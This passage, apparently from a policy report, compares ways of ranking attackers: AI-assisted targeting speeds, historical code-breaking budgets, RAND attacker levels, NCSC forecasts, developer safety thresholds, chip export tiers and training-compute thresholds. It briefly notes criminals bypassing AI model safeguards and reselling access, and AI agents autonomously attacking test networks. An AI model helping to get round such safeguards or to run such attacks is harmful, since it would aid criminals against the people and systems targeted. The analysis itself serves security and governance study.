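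### Approving targets and hitting them

The US military has published unusually specific figures about the speed of AI-assisted targeting. Its Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir supplies, combines satellite images, drone video and other data to mark possible targets. Officers then decide what to do about them.

A targeting officer in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps estimated that he could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it, Bloomberg reported in February 2024. Later that year, Emelia Probasco of CSET wrote that about 20 people in the corps could do work that had taken more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps was aiming for 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions not to attack. At 80 an hour each, that would take 13 people working without a break.

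These figures measure only speed and come from users and exercises, and the comparison with 2003 also reflects two decades of improvements in sensors and communications. Eighty approvals an hour leave 45 seconds for each target, compared with two minutes at the older rate. Bloomberg also reported that the corps' soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. If an officer has only 45 seconds to catch the system's mistakes, the added speed may reduce accuracy.

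Chips are unlikely to be the main limit here. Software that recognises vehicles in images needs far less compute than a language-model agent, and the US military can afford what it needs. The number of trained officers matters more, at least if they are to do more than routinely approve the software's output.

The timing of strikes also depends on political decisions, weather and where aircraft are based. An official at US Central Command told Bloomberg that machine learning had helped identify targets for the American strikes in Iraq and Syria on 2 February 2024. Aircraft hit more than 85 targets with over 125 precision weapons in about half an hour. A single officer working at the rate above could have approved the list in little more than an hour. But the strikes came five days after the drone attack in Jordan that prompted them, because the president had to choose a response, commanders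 wanted good weather, and some of the bombers had to fly from Texas.

The 2026 war with Iran was much larger. Central Command reported striking more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One officer could, in principle, have approved that many in twelve and a half hours, and the military had probably chosen many of them before the war began. Each target still required at least one weapon and an aircraft, ship or launcher within range, and factories replace precision weapons much more slowly than a computer can suggest targets.

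## Ranking attackers by computing budget in cryptography

Code-breaking depends on computing power far more directly than air strikes or propaganda do. An attacker who tries every possible key will eventually find the right one, and the speed of the machines determines how long that takes. Cryptographers could therefore rank attackers by budget and calculate what each could break, long before anyone tried to do the same for AI.

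### The 1996 table

In November 1995, seven cryptographers and computer scientists met in Chicago to work out how long a secret key should be. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, supported the meeting. At the time, American export rules generally limited mass-market encryption software to 40-bit keys. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues published the result in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (1996). A symmetric cipher uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. The most important one was then DES, an American government standard from the 1970s with a 56-bit key.

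The report lists attackers with their budgets, their likely hardware and the time each would need to find a key. These are five of its rows:

| Attacker | Budget | Hardware | 40-bit key | 56-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone hacker | Almost nothing | Spare time on existing computers | 1 week | Infeasible |
| Small business | $10,000 | Programmable chips | 12 minutes | 556 days |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | Custom chips | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours |
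| Big company | $10 million | Custom chips | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | Custom chips | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds |

The small business can buy 25 programmable chips, at $400 each including the card that holds them. Each chip tests 30 million DES keys a second, so together they test 750 million. A 56-bit key has 2^56 possible values, and on average the attacker has to try half of them, which is 2^55 or about 3.6 × 10^16. The search therefore takes:

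3.6 × 10^16 ÷ (7.5 × 10^8) = 4.8 × 10^7 seconds, or 556 days

Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so a 57-bit key would take the same business about three years to find. A 40-bit key is 16 bits shorter than a DES key, so finding it takes 2^16, or 65,536, times less work and only 12 minutes.

The intelligence agency has 30,000 times the small business's budget and can afford to design its own chips, so it finds keys about 4 million times as fast. But a defender can cancel this advantage by adding 22 bits to the key, and Blaze and colleagues point out that strong encryption takes hardly more computing than weak encryption. The agency's $300 million machine would need almost 2 quadrillion years to find a 128-bit key.

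Blaze and colleagues recommended keys of at least 75 bits for immediate use and 90 bits for data that had to stay secret for 20 years. The longer key allowed for improvements in chips, which they assumed would double the computing power available for a given price every 18 months.

### Breaking DES

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, tested the DES figures in 1998 by building a machine to search for a key. *Renting the Cracking Machine* (Curi Martínez and Ramele, 2026) reports that the machine cost $250,000, had 1,856 custom chips and took less than 56 hours. At about 90 billion keys a second, it would have needed around nine days to search every key and about four and a half days on average. EFF was therefore lucky to find the key so early, and the paper is wrong to describe this as a search of all the keys.

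According to the 1996 table, a custom machine at that price should have needed about four hours on average. The real one was almost 30 times slower because its chips were slower than Blaze and colleagues had assumed and each cost several times as much. Even so, a non-profit with the budget of a corporate department broke the government's standard cipher in days.

The price of breaking DES fell for decades. In 1977, Diffie and Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could do it in about a day. In 2006, a machine called COPACOBANA, made of 120 programmable chips, cost under $10,000 and took 8.7 days on average.

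Curi Martínez and Ramele tried the same search on 37 ordinary Amazon servers, rented for $0.34 an hour each. They searched only a tiny fraction of the keys and estimated from the measured speed that finding a key would cost about $1.2 million on average, and that 140,000 servers could do it in about a day. Renting the servers would cost more than 100 times the price of the older machine, COPACOBANA. They conclude that the cloud makes the attack much more accessible, but this is true only in the sense that the attacker doesn't have to build anything.

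General-purpose processors are slow at searching for keys, and gaming cards are much faster. Curi Martínez and Ramele cite a measurement of 3.87 billion keys a second on an RTX 3070. At that rate, one card would find a DES key in about three and a half months on average. An analyst therefore can't predict much from an attacker's budget without also knowing which hardware the attacker will spend it on.

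### Factoring on rented machines

Public-key encryption lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. In RSA, a widely known public-key system, the public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who can find those primes can work out the private key. The best method for finding them on ordinary computers, the number field sieve, is far quicker than trying every possible factor, so RSA keys have to be much longer than those of symmetric ciphers.

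In 1999, a large academic team took seven months to factor a 512-bit RSA key. *Factoring as a Service* describes how Valenta, Cohney and colleagues did it in 2015 in under four hours, for $75, on rented Amazon machines. Their result mattered in practice because about a quarter of web servers that offered encryption in March 2015 still accepted 512-bit keys, a legacy of American export rules.

Spending more made the computation faster, but with diminishing returns. Nearly nine tenths of the work consisted of small independent tasks that any number of machines could share, but the next stage solves a huge system of equations, which requires the machines to keep exchanging data, similar to training an AI model. Valenta and colleagues also could not rent as many cheap spare machines at once as they wanted, because Amazon was running close to capacity.

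### What a state could break

Diffie–Hellman key exchange, another public-key method, lets two computers agree on a secret over an open connection using a large prime number that need not be secret. Many servers used the same few primes. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, describe how an attacker can exploit this by doing most of the work once for each prime. In their 2015 experiment, preparing for a 512-bit prime took about a week, after which they could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. They named the attack Logjam.

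They then estimated that an academic team could attack longer primes of 768 bits, and a state could attack primes of 1,024 bits. According to *NSA in P/poly*, Aaronson's summary of the 2015 estimate, preparing to attack one 1,024-bit prime would take about 45 million years on a single processor core, or a few hundred million dollars' worth of special-purpose hardware. That is a lot to spend on reading one person's messages, but preparing for the most common prime would have let the attacker eavesdrop on 18% of the popular websites that used encryption, and preparing for a second would have opened up 66% of one widely used type of private network. The American programme that includes the National Security Agency (NSA) had a budget of $10.5 billion in 2012, so it could easily have afforded both.

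The 768-bit prediction soon proved correct, though the job took less computing than expected. Adrian and colleagues had estimated 37,000 core-years. In 2016, Kleinjung and colleagues finished it in about 4,900, thanks partly to better software and partly to a mathematical technique that the estimate had left out. By 2019, Adrian and colleagues had cut their estimate for 1,024 bits to about $13 million for hardware that could prepare one prime a year. They warn that such estimates are often wrong by a factor of ten.

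Outsiders cannot check whether the NSA ever did this. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden show that the agency could decrypt a lot of VPN traffic, and the process they describe fits an attack on 1,024-bit primes. Adrian and colleagues acknowledge that the agency may have used another method.

### Forging a fingerprint

SHA-1 is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a 160-bit fingerprint. Software often signs the fingerprint instead of the file, so someone who can make two files with the same fingerprint (a collision) can transfer a signature from one to the other. Finding a collision by brute force would take about 2^80 attempts, but in the mid-2000s cryptographers found a method that needs far fewer.

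In *When Will We See Collisions for SHA-1?* (2012), Bruce Schneier, one of the seven who wrote the 1996 report, published Jesse Walker's forecast of what a SHA-1 collision would cost on rented servers. The forecast cost fell from $2.77 million in 2012 to $173,000 in 2018 and $43,000 in 2021. Schneier concluded that an organised crime syndicate would be able to afford a collision by 2018, and a university research project by 2021.

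Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues produced a SHA-1 collision in 2017, a little earlier than Walker had projected, using about 6,500 years of processor time and 100 years of graphics-card time (*The first collision for full SHA-1*). Three years later, Leurent and Peyrin produced a more dangerous kind of collision, in which the attacker chooses how each file begins (*SHA-1 is a Shambles*). They paid $75,000 to rent 900 gaming cards for two months and wasted some of that money while preparing the attack. They estimated that a repeat would cost $45,000 and an ordinary collision $11,000, about a quarter of Walker's figure for 2021.

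### Why budgets predicted results

The predictions for DES, 768-bit primes and SHA-1 were wrong by factors of 4 to 30. Each budget in the 1996 table, from the small business up, is about 30 times the one before, so even the largest of these errors moves an attacker by only one row.

Budgets were informative because the best public attack was certain to work if it ran for long enough, and anyone could count its steps. Most of the work could be shared among many machines, so an attacker with more money could finish sooner. The attacker could also recognise success immediately. Trying wrong keys on an intercepted message doesn't change it, whereas a company under attack can change its passwords or disconnect a server.

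Designing EFF's chips took skill, but once a design existed, a larger budget mostly meant more copies of it. The table could therefore omit the people, skill and time that RAND later included in its attacker levels.

Even in cryptography, the table covers only the cost of attacking the cipher. A sensible attacker will look for a cheaper way to read the message. Stealing the key, or persuading an employee to hand it over, may require no computing power at all.

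### Better algorithms

The calculation also assumes that nobody has a better attack than the one the analyst knows about. Blaze and colleagues assumed that the ciphers had no shortcuts, but warned that cryptographers consider this assumption rash and that nobody can confirm it for certain by examining a cipher. A shortcut reduces the work for every attacker, and a large enough one can let a student attack a target that previously only a state could.

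Better attack methods made SHA-1 collisions much cheaper to find. At the rental prices Leurent and Peyrin used, a brute-force collision would have cost about $4 billion, compared with $11,000 for their method. Their improvements cut the work about elevenfold, and earlier researchers had found the rest of the savings. Cheaper chips could not have lowered the price nearly as far in the same time.

Better methods have also lowered the estimated requirements for quantum computers, which would attack RSA in a different way. Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, calculated that breaking a 2048-bit key would need 20 million qubits, the quantum equivalent of bits. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, reduced this to under a million, assuming hardware of the same quality, though the calculation would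 take up to a week.

An attacker may also know a shortcut that the public doesn't. IBM's designers of DES knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful technique, in 1974 and kept it secret at the NSA's request until academics discovered it independently over a decade later. An intelligence agency's advantage can therefore include secret mathematics, which a table of computing budgets doesn't show.

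AI models have begun to find shortcuts. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two that its researchers found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other sped up an attack on a shortened version of AES, the cipher that replaced DES. Neither affected any system in use. The work on HAWK took the model about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

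Some attacks of this kind are much easier to check than others. Green (2026), in *some notes about anthropics new results*, explains that anyone can run the code for the HAWK attack, which takes a few hours on a weaker version of the scheme, and see whether it recovers the key. The AES result only speeds up an attack that is still impractical, so nobody can check it by running it. A computer-checked proof can help, but an expert still has to check that it proves the right statement.

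On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced more serious discoveries. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the American post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

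The statement does not name the algorithms or specify how much computing power an attack needs, and the companies are withholding their methods, so outsiders cannot tell which attackers could use the weaknesses. The description "not an immediate threat" could fit an attack that needs a state's computing power, or one that needs little computing power but is known to very few people. The companies do not say whether they found the same weaknesses, but two separate successes within months suggest that other developers with similarly strong models could find some too.

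### Costs that nobody can calculate in advance

Cryptographers can usually estimate how much computation a known attack requires, but not how much research it will take to find a new one. Before Mythos Preview found its attack on HAWK, nobody could have calculated that the search would take 60 hours rather than 600, or that it would succeed at all.

Most operations run by AI agents have the same problem. An agent breaking into a company's network has no fixed list of keys to try, and its chances depend on the model, the software that directs it, the company's mistakes and how quickly its staff react. Doubling the budget for a key search halves the time it takes, but AISI had to run its tests to learn how a larger token budget affected an agent's success rate.

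Results from one model may also reveal little about the next. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the Zero Energy network suggested only that a success would be expensive or beyond that model's ability, yet GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded there every time. To find out what an actor could achieve with a given budget, an analyst therefore has to test the models that the actor can get, on targets like the ones it would attack, and repeat the tests when better models come out.

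## Actor tiers in AI threat and capability assessments

Testing models against realistic targets takes time, and security teams and ministries often have to decide before they have results. Many therefore sort attackers, states or models into a few classes and attach a decision to each class. The 1996 table of code-breakers ranked attackers by money and hardware. Newer AI schemes rank very different things, and several do not count computing power.

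### RAND's five levels of attacker

The best-known scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND (2024) wrote to help AI companies protect their models from theft. A model's weights are its learned parameters, so a thief who copies them gets most of what the developer paid for. The researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and divided hacking and spying operations into five levels of operational capacity.

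| Level | Typical operation | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with general security skills | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional but opportunistic attacks | One person with general security skills | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
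| OC4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 experts, some years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

State backing starts at OC4, where attackers have legal cover and can intercept communications. At OC5, they can also use access that their government has built up over decades. An insider can count as OC3 without money or colleagues, because an employee may already have access that outsiders would spend months trying to get.

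The levels classify operations, not organisations. An intelligence agency that spends two weeks on a minor target is running something like an OC2 operation, and even the strongest states can mount only a few OC5 operations. RAND treats the levels as thresholds on a continuum, and they are unevenly spaced. The budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2 but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, so two OC3 operations can differ more than an OC1 operation differs from an OC2 operation.

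Each OC level has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5. A company at SL3 should be able to stop most OC3 operations, but would probably lose its model to a state agency that made a serious effort. The company first decides which actors it cannot allow to steal the model, then builds the defences for that level.

None of the definitions specifies an amount of computing power, though the budget may cover a little. If the budget also covers wages, an OC4 operation has $100,000 per person for a year's work, which leaves almost nothing for chips. The omission is reasonable for a scale about theft, since copying a file takes hardly any computing.

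Computing power matters more for using a stolen model than for stealing it. RAND points out that a thief needs only enough computing power to run the model, at a cost it put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, whereas training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. The scale therefore helps a company judge who could steal a model, but not how widely the thief could use it.

Two years later, RAND used the same five levels in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which examines how companies can protect the techniques that make their models better or cheaper to train. The report describes 44 ways to obtain such techniques and five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, again matched to OC1 to OC5. A company can choose different levels for different assets, such as strong protection for its weights and ordinary good practice for its techniques.

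Techniques are harder to protect than weights because researchers carry them in their heads. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that attacks through people, such as getting an employee to talk, were highly feasible even for OC1 attackers. Ranking attackers by resources is therefore less useful for assessing this kind of theft.

Stealing a technique can also reduce the number of chips an actor needs. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard about every eight months. An actor that stole two years' worth of these improvements could use its existing cluster to train models that would otherwise need about eight times as much computing power.

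Both reports rest more on expert judgement than on records of attacks. In the 2024 study, most experts commented on fewer than half of the attack types, and the published scores are rough averages of their opinions. The scale gives companies and governments a common vocabulary, but it does not measure the difference between OC3 and OC4.

### Britain's forecasts

Britain's NCSC classifies attackers to warn the organisations they might attack. In January 2024, NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* placed highly capable states in the top class, other capable states, organised criminals and companies that sell hacking services to governments in the middle class, and less-skilled hackers, opportunistic criminals and activists in the lowest. It compared their skill, resources and intent, and forecast how much AI would help each class over the next two years.

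The agency expected novices to gain most in deceiving people, for instance with convincing fraudulent emails, though from a low base. Only the most capable states had a realistic chance of using AI to improve their malicious software substantially. The agency expected no class of actor to get more than minimal help in moving through a network after breaking in.

British intelligence analysts use set terms for ranges of probability. "Unlikely" means roughly 25–35%, "realistic possibility" 40–50%, "likely" 55–75%, "highly likely" 80–90% and "almost certain" at least 95%. Readers can therefore check the forecasts against events, which they cannot do with RAND's levels.

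| Published | Forecast | Stated probability | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AI increases the volume and impact of attacks within two years | Almost certain | Plausible but hard to measure |
| January 2024 | Only actors with good data, expertise and resources make sophisticated use of AI | Highly likely | Right at first, but too confident about data |
| January 2024 | Capable groups sell AI tools to others | Almost certain | Correct |
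| May 2025 | Somebody develops fully automated, advanced attacks by 2027 | Unlikely | Achieved in a test without active defenders |
| June 2026 | Attackers use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028 | Likely | Already starting |
| November 2026 | China, Russia and other states routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028 | Highly likely | Open |
| November 2026 | Criminals or others use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on vital British infrastructure by 2028 | Highly likely | Open |

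The NCSC's 2024 assessment was wrong about what would hold attackers back. The agency expected the main obstacle to be data, and thought that a few states might have collected enough malicious software to train an AI on it. In 2025, the Chinese group GTG-1002 instead opened accounts with Anthropic and used a general-purpose model. The NCSC had seen a realistic possibility that expertise and resources would matter less as better models spread, but expected this to happen later than it did.

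The forecast about volume is hard to judge because the agency's count of nationally significant incidents rose from 89 in the year to August 2024 to 204 in the following year, then fell to 80 in the year after that. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports that most successful attacks in the latest year still relied on known flaws, stolen passwords and deception. Some of those attackers probably used AI, but victims often cannot tell whether they did.

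The timing is also odd. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates in September 2026, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. In late November, the agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, almost three years after its "almost certain" forecast.

In May 2025, NCSC extended the outlook in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. It expected only highly capable states to use AI's full potential in advanced operations, while most other groups would adapt commercial and open models. It also expected skilled criminals to bypass these models' safeguards and sell the result as a service to novices, which matches the trade in resold accounts described earlier.

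In the same assessment, the agency judged fully automated advanced attacks unlikely by 2027 and predicted that skilled people would have to stay involved. The Zero Energy results contradict this forecast in the laboratory, but it may still hold for real companies with active defenders. Events the agency calls "unlikely" should also happen about three times in ten, so one such event would not show that it judges probabilities badly.

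The NCSC's current assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, covers the period to 2028. The agency's annual review, published on 3 November 2026, forecasts the same period and discusses individual states. Constantin reports that the agency considers China best placed to use AI against vital infrastructure and thinks it highly likely that China intends to. Russia is the "most audacious" threat, while groups linked to Iran show how much indiscriminate disruption an attacker can cause.

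AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI mainly to help both criminals and states use existing methods faster and on a larger scale. The agency's head, Richard Horne, made the forecast about old technology in a June speech, which RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* summarises. The forecast doesn't specify a class of attacker, which makes sense because exploiting a well-known flaw no longer requires a skilled team.

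The agency's officials differ somewhat on whether attackers or defenders benefit more from AI. Its chief technology officer for architecture, Dave Chismon, argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the annual review expects defenders to keep a structural advantage because they control the systems under attack. Both views could be right if defenders have this advantage but are slow to use it.

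Computing power has almost no role in these forecasts. The 2024 assessment lists "equipment" with expertise, time and money as necessary for advanced uses, but does not discuss it further. The forecasts mostly lead to advice and spending. Alongside the review, the agency announced £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses across the economy, and £60 million for the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents. On 1 December, after the Zero Energy results, the agency told organisations to reassess their risk and expose less to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

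### Actors in developers' safety frameworks

AI developers use classes of actor to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Their safety frameworks often define dangerous abilities by describing who a model could help. The 2025 versions of three frameworks differ in the actors they describe.

| Developer and field | What the model could do | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, "High" | Give meaningful help in creating a known threat | A novice with basic relevant training |
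| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, "Critical" | Enable the development of a highly dangerous new threat | An expert |
| Anthropic, "CBRN-3" | Give significant help in making and using weapons of mass destruction | People with, for example, a science degree |
| Anthropic, "CBRN-4" | Substantially improve a weapons programme | A state with moderate resources and expert teams |
| Google DeepMind, "CBRN uplift 1" | Increase the expected harm on a severe scale | Actors with low to medium resources |
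| OpenAI, cybersecurity, "Critical" | Attack well-protected systems without human help | Nobody in particular |

Developers assessing the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons start with novices because there are so many of them and they have the most to gain from a model's help. A state with a weapons laboratory already employs people who know what a model could teach a novice.

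A threshold of this kind can be tested in an experiment. In 2025, Anthropic asked people to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some using only the internet and others also using its model Claude Opus 4. Experts' scores for the plans averaged about 25% for the first group and 63% for the second. The company could not rule out that the model had reached the CBRN-3 threshold, so it released the model with stronger safeguards as a precaution. The groups were small, and a good plan is still far from a weapon, but the trial did measure how much the model helped the kind of person named in the threshold.

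Nobody can run such a trial on a state weapons programme, so developers must infer the effect on states from experts' opinions and the model's performance on difficult scientific tasks. The higher thresholds therefore rest on weaker evidence than the lower ones, although they describe greater dangers.

OpenAI defines its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity without reference to the type of user. A model reaches the threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. Under the 2025 framework, a "High" model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a "Critical" one needs them during development too.

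An assessment of an ability like this can sensibly leave out the user. If the model does the planning and the technical work, it matters little whether a novice or a military officer sets the goal. A success such as GPT-6.2 Astra's on Zero Energy is therefore relevant evidence, even though AISI did not simulate any particular attacker.

OpenAI considers users again when it decides who may have the model. It reserves the more permissive version for approved security specialists, ranking people by trust regardless of their computing power.

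Developers also specify which thieves they expect their security to stop. Anthropic's 2025 security standard for models near CBRN-3 covered criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most insiders, but excluded state programmes that specifically target the company. This scope is close to RAND's SL3. Google DeepMind's framework refers to RAND's security levels directly. A company can use one class of actor to decide that a model is dangerous and another to decide how well to guard it. A model that would help only novices may still need protection from crime syndicates, because a syndicate could steal and publish it.

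### The American country tiers

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which divided countries into three tiers and limited how many advanced AI chips companies could export to each.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
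| 2 | Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland and the Emirates | A national cap, with exceptions |
| 3 | China, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes | Generally none |

The cap for a Tier 2 country was 790 million units of total processing performance through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. That is about 3% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. A government that signed a security agreement with the United States could get twice the cap.

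The exceptions were larger than the cap. A company from outside Tier 3 that met strict security conditions could install up to about 320,000 H100s in a Tier 2 country by the end of 2027. Trusted companies based in Tier 1 could place chips in Tier 2 countries more freely, as long as they kept no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one of them. Buyers of up to about 1,700 H100s a year were also exempt. The rule therefore favoured large foreign companies that accepted American conditions over governments that wanted their own clusters.

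The rule rationed computing power, but how much a country already had did not determine its tier. Norway was in the top tier and India in the middle tier because of their relations with Washington. China was in the bottom tier, although only the United States had more AI chips. The Tony Blair Institute's ranking by servers, described earlier, puts China in the top group. Both rankings are reasonable, since a government would want to deny more chips to a strong rival.

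The middle tier was too broad to describe a threat. It put Switzerland with countries where smuggling was a much greater concern, and only ten of the EU's 27 members were in Tier 1. The rule's security conditions already required checks on buyers and shipments everywhere, without a national cap. Supporters could argue that the tiers were meant to stop chips from leaking to China through third countries, and that smugglers would choose whichever country had the weakest controls, but that is a reason for the same checks everywhere.

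The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The Commerce Department said the rule would burden American companies and had damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status".

The government did not replace it with a new list of tiers. It issued guidance on smuggling and on the use of Huawei's chips, and negotiated large sales country by country, as with the campus in Abu Dhabi. Under the November 2026 rule on data centres abroad, treatment again depends partly on location, but a company in Malaysia now faces different treatment depending on who owns it and whom it serves.

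### Training thresholds

The withdrawn rule also restricted exports of the weights of closed models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Lawmakers have used such thresholds elsewhere to decide which developers need supervision. The thresholds rank models, but they can stand in for a ranking of developers because only a rich organisation can afford a large training run.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These obligations have applied since August 2025. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is unusually capable or widely used.

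President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for training runs. Developers who planned a larger run had to tell the government about their safety tests and how they protected the model's weights. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations.

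Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold and below the American one. GPT-6 Astra is far above both. At Meta's training efficiency and OpenAI's cost of about $2 per H100-hour, a run at the European threshold (10^25 FLOP) costs around $16 million and one at the American threshold (10^26 FLOP) around $160 million. The general thresholds therefore separate companies with tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to spend from everyone else.

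Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend using compute thresholds as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, not to determine how dangerous a model is. They point out that a developer can estimate the size of a training run before starting it, outsiders can check the estimate, and small developers avoid the paperwork.

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between training compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. A fixed threshold can quickly become outdated. If the efficiency trend cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues continued for three years after 2023, developers could match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP using about 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP, less than one-twentieth of the threshold. Models also improve when they get more tokens at the time of use, which the training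 figure does not include.

Kimi K2, the open-weight model discussed earlier, is an example of this gap. It uses about 32 billion parameters for each token, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, which gives a total of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the European threshold. The Commission could still designate the model as posing systemic risk, but the law does not presume that it does.

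California's law of September 2025 partly corrects for the use of models as a stand-in for actors. It covers developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It therefore ranks developers as well as models, but does not account for anyone who later downloads a model or buys access to it.

### One group under every scheme

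If a private group of ten skilled hackers spent its entire $1 million budget on H100s at the median advertised price of $3.53 an hour, it would get about 283,000 chip-hours. At Meta's efficiency, that amounts to 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP of training.

| Scheme | What it ranks | Role of computing power | Where the group falls | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Operations | Part of the budget at most | Top of OC3 | A developer needs SL3 to stop it |
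| NCSC, 2024 | Attackers | Barely mentioned | Middle class, with organised criminals | Warnings and advice |
| OpenAI, biology, "High" | Help to a novice | None | Probably a class of novices | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, "Critical" | A model's abilities | None | No class | Safeguards during development |
| US country tiers, withdrawn | States | The thing rationed | Its country's tier | Whether chips need a licence |
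| EU threshold | Models | The measure | 3.5% of the threshold | No duties for systemic risk |
| US order, revoked | Models | The measure | 0.35% of the general threshold, 3.5 times the biological one | A report only for a biological model |

RAND's scale and the training thresholds give the most different results. RAND places the group in the middle of its scale, level with the world's better-known criminal hackers, but the group falls below the general thresholds and would still do so with ten times as much money. That is reasonable for a law about companies that build leading models, but a government that used the European threshold to look for dangerous groups would miss this one.

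The biological threshold in the revoked order gives the opposite result. A run of 10^23 operations would cost the group under $300,000, so it could have had to report a biological model to the government, even though its members are hackers who might know nothing about biology. OpenAI would count them as novices in biology if they had only basic training in it, whereas the NCSC would count them as skilled, so a skill label is of little use unless it specifies the task.

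Anthropic's weapons thresholds have a different gap. If the ten people were experienced biologists, they would know far more than the science graduates in CBRN-3 but have much less money than the state programmes in CBRN-4. A model could help them a great deal without clearly meeting either threshold, so Anthropic would have to identify the risk in its broader risk assessment.

Under the country tiers, the group would have been in Tier 1 in Berlin and Tier 2 in Warsaw, with the same people and money. The difference would hardly have affected it, because $1 million buys only about 30 H100s and the exemption for small buyers covered 1,700 a year. The November 2026 rule would hardly affect it either, because it could pay for a cluster above the threshold for only two weeks.

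RAND's scale is the hardest to apply to operations that use AI agents. It compares an operation to the work of a certain number of people, so an analyst should count the agents' work as well as the staff's. Suppose the group spent $100,000 on a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra but without its safeguards. That would pay for almost 600 attacks like those in the Zero Energy test. If each attack replaced 20 hours of expert work, which is AISI's estimate for an easier network, the agents would add about six person-years to the five that ten people can supply in six months.

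That would more than double the group's labour, but the total would still be far below the 100 person-years of an OC4 operation. The comparison is rough, because agents can do a large amount of one kind of work without covering all the professions on an OC4 team. The group would also lack the legal cover and the access to communications networks that a state gives its own hackers.

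## Whether little computing power means little danger

A government that looked only at training runs would overlook the ten hackers with $1 million, because it would assume their small computing budget meant low risk. Kembery calls this thinking the "Big Compute" paradigm. On this view, powerful models come from a few companies with huge, visible data centres, so a government can track the danger by watching them.

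Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Dangerous abilities appear only in models trained with a great deal of computing power.
2. Actors without that much computing power cannot get such models.
3. If they did get one, they could not run it on a harmful scale.
4. Defenders with more resources would stay ahead of them anyway.

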